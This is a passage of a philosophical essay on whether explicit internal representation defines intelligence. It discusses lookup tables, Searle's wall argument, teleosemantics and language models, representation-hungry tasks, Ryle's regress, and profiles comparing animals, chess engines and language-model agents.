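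The weak point in Shieber's argument is its assumption that the judge's questions are chosen at random. Real judges ask predictable questions, and a table of common exchanges might do well against an unimaginative judge. Shieber also claims only that Block's machine gives us no reason to doubt that passing the test proves intelligence, not that passing does prove it. His *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) uses the age of the universe to estimate the longest test such a machine could pass, and shows that the time needed for communication shortens the estimate.

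A behaviourist could exclude the table by adding to the definition of intelligence that the storage a system needs must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thinks this concedes his point, because the condition is about what happens inside the machine. Shieber agrees that the condition is internal, but argues that a test of behaviour alone can show whether a machine meets it. Both can be right, because Block is discussing what intelligence is and Shieber is discussing how we can recognise it.

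Another of Block's examples avoids the storage problem. A computer could imitate a person for years with the same equipment by calculating the movements of all the particles in the person's body. Block thinks that this machine isn't intelligent either, but that seems much less clear than for the table, because the simulation would include whatever processes in the person do the thinking. Block made a similar suggestion about a machine that works from a description of someone's psychological mechanisms, but Shieber reports that Block later said that suggestion went too far.

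McDermott disputes the verdict on the table. If cognitive science eventually produces a program that works like a human mind, another program could run it on every possible conversation and store the results, so nobody would have to think up the replies. The table would then be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott argues that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credit to the original. This is a good answer to Block's claim that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. It is less convincing as a defence of the table, because whatever reasoning produced the replies took place before the judge asked anything, just as storing the answers to 10,000 multiplications removes the need to multiply.

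The dispute matters little to Coelho Mollo, because his symptoms of intelligence can mislead in contrived cases and still be useful for real animals and machines. This is reasonable for choosing what to study, but the proposed criterion is a claim about what makes behaviour intelligent, so its supporters can't set contrived cases aside in the same way.

Yetman gives evidence that language models can do more than repeat memorised text, which they sometimes do, although some critics describe them as enormous lookup tables. Researchers showed a language model sixty examples pairing colour names with numerical codes, all from a limited part of the spectrum. They then gave it codes from a different part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired names and codes at random. It scored 36% when they changed all the pairings but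 kept the relations between colours the same. The model was unlikely to have seen the altered pairs during training, so it must have used something about the relations between colours.

### Whether computation is in the eye of the observer

All of this assumes there is a fact about which program a machine is running. The philosopher John Searle denied this in the early 1990s. He argued that under the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of movements among its molecules had the same structure as the program. On this view, whether something is a computer depends on whether people choose to interpret it as computing. If Searle is right, the difference between a chess engine and Block's table would also depend on the observer.

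Suppose a program passes through states A, B and C, while a wall passes through molecular states w₁, w₂ and w₃. An observer can label w₁ as A, w₂ as B and w₃ as C, and under this labelling the wall will appear to have run the program.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that running a program requires much more than this. A program determines what would happen after different inputs as well as what does happen, so the wall would have to respond correctly to those other inputs too. Chalmers added that if a program's state has several parts, separate parts of the physical system must correspond to them. A program that stores a chessboard square by square needs 64 such parts, each with 13 possible states, one for an empty square and one for each type and colour of piece. When a knight moves, the right two parts must change while the other 62 stay the same, and the right parts must also change for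 every other legal move the players might have made. There is no reason to think any labelling of a wall's molecules would meet these conditions.

Searle foresaw that stricter definitions might exclude the wall, but thought they would not solve the deeper problem, that nothing in physics makes a state a symbol. He has a point about labels. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if high means 0. The observer chooses the labels, but that choice does not affect how the output voltage depends on the inputs.

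The proposed criterion needs only facts about whether one part of a machine reads a state and what would change if that state were different. These facts don't depend on how anyone labels the voltages. Experimenters rely on the same kind of fact when they alter a network's activity and observe its next move.

### Representing the world or representing text

Chalmers's reply doesn't settle what a machine's states are about, because the same program could play two games that have different pieces but equivalent rules. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about maps and other structures. Several sets of things can stand in the same relations, so structure alone doesn't determine which set a state represents.

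In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the internal states of a language model trained only on text are ever about things in the world, such as dogs or rainstorms, or only about patterns in language. They argue that at least some language models have internal states and outputs with meaning of their own.

*Teleosemantics*, an influential way to decide what a state is about, bases meaning on function. A toad's brain, for example, has states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies, which helps explain why natural selection favoured them. The states therefore have the function of responding to such objects, and represent them even when a toad snaps at something else by mistake.

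*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses this theory to challenge claims about language models. The first stage of training trains a network to predict text, and the paper concludes that the resulting states represent statistics about which words occur together. Later training, which depends on people's writing and their judgements of the model's answers, redirects the states towards human beliefs.

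Suppose that everyone who rates a model's answers wrongly believes that a certain museum is open on Mondays, so training rewards the model for answering "open". The model's internal state is false if it represents the museum, but true if it represents what the raters believe.

Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough to natural selection to give a network's states functions. Training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutations are random, but they consider this difference irrelevant. They also suggest that a model may represent the world in order to predict text. The toad example supports this suggestion, because selection favoured toads that left more offspring, and the toad's internal state helped them do so by tracking prey. Similarly, a state in a network might persist through training because it tracks something that the text depends on.

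The Othello network gives some support to this reply, because it predicted legal moves even for impossible boards, about which it can't have stored statistics. A sceptic could answer that the network had learned general rules about sequences of symbols, which happen to match the rules about discs. Othello can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because a game's moves correspond exactly to its transcript.

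Later training might connect a language model more directly to the world. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of this training requires a model to match its answers to how things are, which could give it functions concerned with the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that the human raters have this connection and the model has it only through them. He adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to find food and escape danger, whereas language models are selected for producing adequate language.

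Cojocariu's objection is strong when people's approval is the only standard, but weaker when training rewards a model for being right regardless of what people think. Zhang and colleagues, for example, based part of a model's reward on whether the events it predicted happened. A false belief shared by all the raters would not help the model earn that part of the reward.

Teleosemantics also has trouble with accidental duplicates. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact physical duplicate of a person that comes into existence by accident. Because it has no history, its brain states would represent nothing on a strict version of the theory. By the same reasoning, if someone typed in all of a trained network's weights by chance, the copy would do everything the original does without representing anything. Under a criterion that relied on this theory, one network would be intelligent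 and the other would not, even though they now work identically. Coelho Mollo explicitly rejects notions of intelligence that favour systems with one type of origin.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) prefers Nicholas Shea's account, which relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements but still considers what a representation does within a larger system. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly holds that a match between a model's states and the world isn't enough to give those states content about the world, but could do so if the model exploits the match to succeed at a task. The colour experiment suggests this kind of use, because the model used relations between colours to name ones it hadn't been shown, but the experimenters didn't intervene on its internal states.

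In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats language models as scientists treat their own models, and concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct. This may be correct about what a whole language model represents for its users, but it leaves open what the model's internal states represent for the processes that read them. Similarly, a chess program can be a product for its owner while its stored position represents a board for its search procedure.

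*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have competence relevant to the world, at least for understanding, without having states directed at the world. If so, the proposed criterion might deny intelligence to a language model that gives excellent advice about medicine or bridges, because its explicit states are about human beliefs. A defender could avoid this by requiring explicit states that the system can reason with, whatever determines their content, but the criterion would then no longer require representations of the world.

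## Whether the distinction separates intelligent from merely adaptive behaviour

Even if the criterion accepts explicit states regardless of what they represent, it must still classify real cases correctly. The claim that explicit representation is necessary for intelligence is harder to refute than the claim that it is sufficient, because intelligent behaviour often concerns things that are not present.

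### Acting on what is absent

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, accepted that Brooks's robots can do their jobs without internal representations, but pointed out that the robots' surroundings supply a signal that can drive the behaviour directly. They called a problem *representation-hungry* if no such signal is available. The signal may be missing because the relevant thing is absent, as tomorrow's coffee is for someone buying the beans tonight, or because it is abstract, meaning that its instances have no common appearance. The pope's belongings, for example, include a ring and robes, which look nothing alike.

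The main example was a monkey's choice of opponents. Macaques that groom a high-ranking female tend to get her support in fights, so fighting them is unwise. Other macaques often avoid an animal they have seen grooming such a female, and continue to do so long after the grooming has ended. To do this, they seem to need some internal record of what they saw and of who ranks where.

Clark and Toribio presented this as an empirical challenge. They thought it conceivable that someone would explain such behaviour without representations, but said that nobody had yet done so and that it was therefore too early to conclude that minds in general do without them. Their argument gives the necessity claim only limited support. It suggests that some intelligent behaviour depends on internal stand-ins, but not that all of it does, and a stand-in for a past event can be a simple record without a world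 model.

Facchin replies that the challenge depends on a false assumption, because something else in the environment may supply the information even if the thing itself gives no signal. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, some 60 kilometres away. She has no mental map of the city. She follows signs to the train, takes the metro for three stops and walks up the stairs to the cathedral. If she gets lost, she can ask someone or look at her phone.

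He also describes expert bartenders, who line up different glasses in the order of the drinks requested so they don't have to remember the list. Several species of wasp use chemicals to mark places they have already searched. Some robots with no memory store can learn a T-shaped maze because their position relative to the walls preserves the information they need. Even the macaques may have an easier method. Dominant monkeys give conspicuous signals and allies tend to stay close together, so a monkey could learn by association which animals to avoid.

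This is good advice for experimenters, who should rule out such aids before crediting an animal with a memory. It is less successful as a reply to Clark and Toribio. Every passenger at Malpensa sees the same signs. Someone going to a football match can read them all and get off at a different stop, so the signs can't explain why Benedetta goes to the cathedral. Something about her must specify her destination. Facchin considers the related question of how she selects the right signs, and answers that he is only denying that the information is unavailable, not explaining what happens in her head. However, the criterion is about what happens in her head.

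Facchin also argues only that environments *generally* supply the information. He sets aside dreaming as exceptional and says he isn't committed to the view that environmental information is always enough. But even some exceptions are a problem for someone who holds that no cognition involves representations, and experimenters have produced several. When the researchers switched off the wind and moved the landmark, the fly could still see the landmark, but nothing in view indicated where the wind had come from. The rats avoided a lever after the experimenters had spoiled its food, even though they got no food during the test to remind them.

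His reply works better for abstract targets. Researchers trained a simple network to distinguish the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks, although no single feature of the sound separates them. The network was highly accurate even though it had no middle layer in which to form an internal representation. In neuroscientists' terms, the difference was already nearly explicit in the echo, because weighted sums of the echo's parts could reveal it. Responding to something abstract is therefore a poor sign of internal representation, and a weaker one than responding to something absent.

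Facchin also argues from what believers in representation say about perception. A round image on the retina could come from a small ball nearby or from one twice as large and twice as far away, so even the shape in front of an animal gives an ambiguous signal. Signals from a moving arm also reach the brain too late to guide the movement. By Clark and Toribio's definition, then, seeing and moving are already representation-hungry, and simple robots do both. If so, either the challenge has been answered or the definition includes too much. The second conclusion seems more reasonable, because an ambiguous or slightly late signal is still a signal, whereas the fly had none from the wind once it had stopped.

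Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, argue that thinking about absent things requires representations only if more basic forms of cognition do. They may be right about when philosophers should use the word "representation", but experiments can still distinguish an animal that responds to a present signal from one that relies on a stored state, whatever that state is called.

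### Learning from mistakes

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski defend a version of the necessity claim by considering how rational agents fail. A student called Alice waits at a bus stop that has no timetable because she remembers that the bus usually comes at 9:05. She doesn't know that the company cancelled the service the day before. Waiting won't get her to the university, but she isn't irrational, because waiting is a sensible way to reach her goal given her false belief. A dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has removed is in a similar position.

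They also state the argument formally:

1. Alice is rational.
2. If she is rational and represents her situation well enough, she chooses means that are likely to work.
3. She has chosen means that are not likely to work.
4. Therefore she does not represent her situation well enough.

The conclusion follows, but it would also be true of an agent that represented nothing. To conclude that Alice *mis*represents her situation, we have to add that a false belief best explains what she does. It clearly does, since nothing about a bare pole would make anyone arrive there just before 9:05.

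Bielecka and Miłkowski extend the argument to processes inside the agent and claim that learning from mistakes requires at least a rudimentary form of representation. Coelho Mollo lists learning among the features of intelligence, so this would make representation necessary for intelligence. But a model-free learner has no world model and still learns from its mistakes by correcting stored values. So the argument shows at most that a learner needs some internal state that can be wrong.

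They might not count a model-free learner as representing anything, because they require a system to be sensitive to whether its states are accurate, not just to an error signal. In their view, Watt's governor and bacterial chemotaxis involve only tracking. A governor that compared two independent speed indicators could begin to check its own accuracy. But if model-free learning also fails their test, some learning happens without representation, and the argument no longer covers every system that learns.

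### Ryle, Carroll and the expert

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked a stronger version of the necessity claim, that an action is intelligent only if the agent first thinks about how to do it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim she can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't notice when a maxim applies or doesn't see how to apply it.

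Giving someone another maxim about when to use the others won't make him act intelligently, because he also has to apply that one intelligently. More generally, if every intelligent act needed an earlier act of intelligent thinking, that thinking would need an earlier act too, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world where no one can get a loan because no one has any money.

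He finds the same problem in a puzzle by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Suppose a pupil accepts these two statements:

1. It is raining.
2. If it is raining, the match is off.

A pupil accepts two statements that together imply that the match is off. He understands the conclusion but doesn't see that it follows. His teacher adds a third statement, that if statements 1 and 2 are true, the match is off. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't draw the conclusion. A fourth statement, that if 1, 2 and 3 are true, the match is off, doesn't help either. The pupil lacks the ability to infer one statement from others, and adding more statements can't supply it.

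Hertzberg (2023) argues in *Acting Automatically* that people must be able to use some skills without guidance. To follow an instruction manual, for example, one has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If that skill also required instructions, following them would require further skills and instructions, without end.

Computers avoid the regress in the same way. A chess engine reads the position and applies the rules to it, but its circuits carry out the instructions without reading a further rule about how to apply them. The regress therefore refutes the claim that explicit representation must guide *every* step of an intelligent process. It leaves open whether an intelligent system needs some explicit representations, which other processes read without consulting any further ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* likewise warns against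 treating his argument as a refutation of the view that inner states of grasping propositions distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour. It adds that describing the dispute in terms of mental representations already assumes something Ryle would not grant.

Ryle anticipated the reply that a good reasoner who has never studied logic knows its rules "implicitly". He called this a shuffle, because it credits the reasoner with hidden knowledge of a formula without explaining how she applies it. His objection doesn't apply to the sense of "implicit" used here, which doesn't require a hidden formula.

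He also thought that rules are useful mainly to learners. A good cook doesn't need to recall a recipe line by line, as a beginner may. If so, skill can improve as explicit steps drop out, the opposite of what the criterion might lead us to expect. But an expert who no longer thinks about the steps may still have explicit representations in the sense that matters here. A typist who has stopped thinking about individual letters may well have brain states that specify the next few keys and are read directly by the processes controlling her fingers.

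Some skills do become rigid. Ryle distinguished drill, which teaches a recruit to march without thinking, from training, which teaches him to read a map and notice his own errors. The devaluation experiments can distinguish the two in animals. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants behaves as if drilled. Refuting the necessity claim would require an expert who adjusts to changed circumstances without explicitly representing them, whereas Ryle's examples show only that experts needn't recite rules.

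*Is there a future for AI without representation?* argues that people consider representation necessary for intelligence because they assume that intelligence requires central control. A central controller needs descriptions to work from, but loosely connected layers like those Brooks used may not. The paper considers this approach promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones. So far, however, robots of this kind have shown competence at errands such as collecting cans, which is much less general than the competence Coelho Mollo requires.

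### What representation explains

Coelho Mollo objects to the popular hypothesis that computation over internal representations produces intelligent behaviour. He argues that merely having representations can't be what distinguishes intelligent behaviour from other behaviour, because cognitive scientists also use representations to explain perceptual biases, unlearned tendencies and rigid routines.

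He proposes a narrower hypothesis, which derives the kind of processing needed from his four features of intelligent behaviour:

- Generality requires a system to use the same stored information in different circumstances.
- Learning requires it to change what it has stored in the light of experience.
- Flexibility requires it to combine stored representations in new ways.
- Goal-directedness requires processing that steers behaviour towards the system's goals, whether or not it represents those goals explicitly.

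The representations must therefore be at least somewhat storable, reusable and combinable. Language has these properties to a high degree. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog", because both sentences are built from the same parts. Coelho Mollo doesn't insist that brains use a language-like code. Parts that overlap a little and combine by loose rules may be enough, and neural networks can have such parts.

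He regards even this hypothesis as a partial explanation, partly because intelligent behaviour of limited generality, such as finding one's way or dealing with companions, may need only map-like or tree-like structures. Behaviour that is less general still may need only simpler ones. On this view, richly combinable representations explain only some forms of intelligence. The other forms may still involve representation, since a map is a representation too, and earlier in the paper he says that the core features of intelligence arguably require computation over representations. His conclusion therefore weakens the necessity claim less than it first appears to.

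His other reason is that behaviour also depends on things outside the head. People store information in notes, landmarks and one another, and what counts as a flexible response depends on what a body can do. An explanation based only on Benedetta's internal states would leave out the signs she followed to the cathedral. Facchin's examples support this modest point more convincingly than they answer Clark and Toribio.

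Facchin also cites Largo's *Beyond representation: rethinking intelligence in the age of LLMs* (*Synthese*, 2025), which takes a harder line. *Rethinking intelligence*, a conference abstract on the same theme, sets out such an argument step by step. It argues against the view, which it traces to Fred Dretske, that intelligence requires internal states whose meaning helps cause behaviour.

The abstract's objection to the first requirement is that mental representation is a scientifically problematic concept, and that several definitions of intelligence in psychology, neuroscience and AI do not use it. Its objection to the second is that a physical state causes behaviour, but researchers may assign the state's content for practical reasons, so the content itself may cause nothing. If intelligence required content that causes behaviour, even people might not qualify.

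The first argument is a weak reply to the necessity claim. A concept can be hard to define even if the thing it describes is essential, and a definition of intelligence can leave out the mechanism that produces it. The second argument is a real problem for criteria based on meaning, but it has less force against a criterion based on explicitness. Researchers can show that other processes read a state, as they did with the fly's compass, without deciding whether the state's content causes anything.

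*Rethinking intelligence* recommends judging a system's intelligence by how successfully it behaves, how complex its mechanism is and the conditions under which it learns. It describes language models as less intelligent than people in important respects, partly because they need far more examples than a child does. The last two standards concern how a system works or learns, so even this approach doesn't rely on behaviour alone.

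### Models that pursue nothing

The claim that explicit representation is sufficient for intelligence is easier to test. A weather simulator divides the atmosphere into cells, stores the temperature, pressure and wind in each one, and repeatedly reads all these values to calculate the next set. It can forecast the weather days ahead, and forecasters can raise the sea temperature in the model to see what would follow. But the simulator has no goals that its forecasts could serve.

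A defender can reply that the criterion applies to behaviour, and that the simulator doesn't behave. Engineers could change that by connecting it to motors that close a building's shutters whenever it predicts a gale. The building would act on an explicit forecast, which no thermostat can do. But the system would still do only one thing, for a purpose the engineers chose, and if the shutters jammed, it would keep sending them the same command.

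A chess engine is a more impressive case of the same kind. It selects its own moves and pursues a goal against an opponent who tries to prevent it. But it is narrow in the way that led Coelho Mollo to deny that Deep Blue is intelligent, and more chess knowledge wouldn't help, because the engine would still only be able to play chess.

Others have questioned whether better models lead to meaning or understanding. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) discusses the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposal to build systems around world models, because he thinks language models lack the planning and contact with the physical world that real intelligence needs. The paper objects that a world model is "a representation without a practice". It argues that meaning comes from the practice of giving and assessing reasons, so making a model more detailed does not bring it closer to meaning. *The Vector Grounding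 Problem* argues more narrowly that a system whose states represent the world need not have a mind or understand language. Neither claim is directly about intelligence, but both are reasons to doubt that a good model is enough for everything people associate with intelligence.

A system with a good model and a purpose can still fall short if it uses the model poorly. Ryle describes someone who has memorised a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley. If this person learns how far Nettlebed is from Henley but can't work out how far it is from Oxford, Ryle would say that they don't really know the distance from Oxford to Henley. He contrasts "museum-possession" of knowledge with "workshop-possession". GPT-5 gained almost nothing on average from a perfect simulator, so it had the simulator's knowledge mostly in the museum sense.

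One could make the criterion sufficient by adding that the system must use its representations for many purposes, adapt them to new circumstances, pursue goals of its own and learn. But these additions are close to Coelho Mollo's description of intelligent behaviour. A system that met them all would count as intelligent whether or not its representations were explicit, so requiring explicit representations would add nothing to the definition.

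### Six systems compared

The criterion combines several questions that can have different answers: whether a system has an explicit state that tracks something, whether it has a world model, whether it can use its representations offline, and whether it can work out what would have happened in a past case if something had been different.

In this table, "no" means we understand the mechanism well enough to rule the ability out, and "not shown" means nobody has demonstrated it.

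| System | Explicit state | World model | Offline use | Counterfactual inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's governor | only to the valve | no | no | no |
| *E. coli* | only to the processes that control tumbling and methylation | not shown | a brief memory, used only for comparison with the present | not shown |
| Fruit fly | yes, for heading and goal | for heading only | yes, for a remembered direction | not shown |
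| Rat | yes, for places and rewards | probably, though simpler predictions explain much of the evidence | yes, but its role in choice is disputed | represents a rejected option; full inference not shown |
| Chess engine | yes, for the position | yes, with the rules built into code | yes, for positions that have not occurred | can replay a past position, but has nothing hidden to infer |
| Current language-model agent | yes in its written notes; less clear inside the network | partial and uneven | yes, when it reasons in text | sometimes; reliability unclear |

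Facchin cites strains of bacteria and yeast that prepare for a stress when they detect a cue that usually precedes it. A fixed link from the cue to the response could produce this behaviour, as with the cow in the cold air, so it does not by itself show that the bacterium's entries are too low. A cell that could use the same prediction for several purposes would be better evidence of a world model.

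The language-model agent is the hardest to assess. Its notes are explicit in an obvious sense, since the network reads them, but the evidence about networks' internal states comes mostly from smaller or older networks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that networks of different designs may arrange their internal states in similar ways without being sensitive to the same property of the input. The agent's entries for a world model and counterfactual inference rest largely on GlobeBench and the test with hidden program inputs, and the latter used models that are now out of date.

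### Where a line could go

The most natural place to draw a line is between *E. coli* and the fly. On the fly's side, several processes can use an internal state when the thing it represents is absent. This criterion is close to Sterelny's idea of decoupling, but the chess engine also meets it and so would count as intelligent.

If the line instead required a system to run a world model through several steps, the chess engine would pass easily, the fly would probably fail, and the rat's result would be uncertain. If it required counterfactual inference with hidden circumstances, every animal in the table would fail on present evidence. The rat does no better than the engine in any column, so no line based on these four questions can include the rat and exclude the engine, even though the rat can find food, avoid danger, look after its young and learn new tasks, while the engine only plays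 chess.

The questions can still provide evidence. If R is the feature we look for and I is intelligence, then by Bayes' rule

odds(I given R) = odds(I) × P(R | I) / P(R | not I)

How strongly an explicit representation indicates intelligence could depend heavily on how "explicit" is defined, as some invented percentages illustrate. Suppose that any state that some process can read directly counts as explicit, and that 95% of intelligent systems and 90% of other systems have one. Finding such a state would multiply the odds that a system is intelligent by only about 1.06. Suppose instead that a state counts only if several processes can use it offline, and that 90% of intelligent systems and 10% of other systems have one. Finding one would multiply the odds by 9.

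An explicit model is probably better evidence of intelligence in an unfamiliar animal than in an unfamiliar program. A nervous system that can use information flexibly and offline takes a lot of resources to support, so evolution would rarely maintain one in an animal that used it for a single task. Engineers often build systems with this ability for a single task.

### A profile instead of a line

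Another option is to describe each system by its answers to all four questions, and by how widely it can use each ability. This would predict behaviour much better than calling a system intelligent or not, because each answer implies different behaviour. An animal that stores a direction can return to its course after a disturbance. If it also has a model of the routes, it should avoid a newly blocked passage without having to try it again. If it can infer hidden circumstances, it should be able to tell a bad decision from a good one that ended badly.

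A profile also accommodates partial abilities, such as the fly's world model for its heading alone, which a single verdict would hide.

But profiles don't always produce a ranking. One system clearly ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. The chess engine has a more accurate model of its world than a language-model agent, but the agent can consider a far wider range of situations. To decide which is more intelligent, we would have to weigh accuracy against breadth, and the profiles don't determine how much weight each should get.

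There is also a risk that the word "intelligent" will lose its use, a problem Coelho Mollo raises for people who want to attribute a little intelligence to almost everything, including bacteria and plants. If all we mean is that a bacterium processes information in a way that helps it, we can call it cognitive, and calling it slightly intelligent adds nothing. He therefore keeps a behavioural threshold for intelligence. A profile of internal abilities could be used alongside this threshold, with behaviour determining whether a system counts as intelligent and the profile helping to explain how it produces that behaviour.

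This arrangement gives up the original proposal's most ambitious claim, that explicit representation defines intelligence. A system that met the behavioural standard by some unfamiliar means would count as intelligent too. The proposal would also become harder to refute. One intelligent agent without explicit representations would disprove the claim that they are necessary, but under this arrangement it would only be another case to record.
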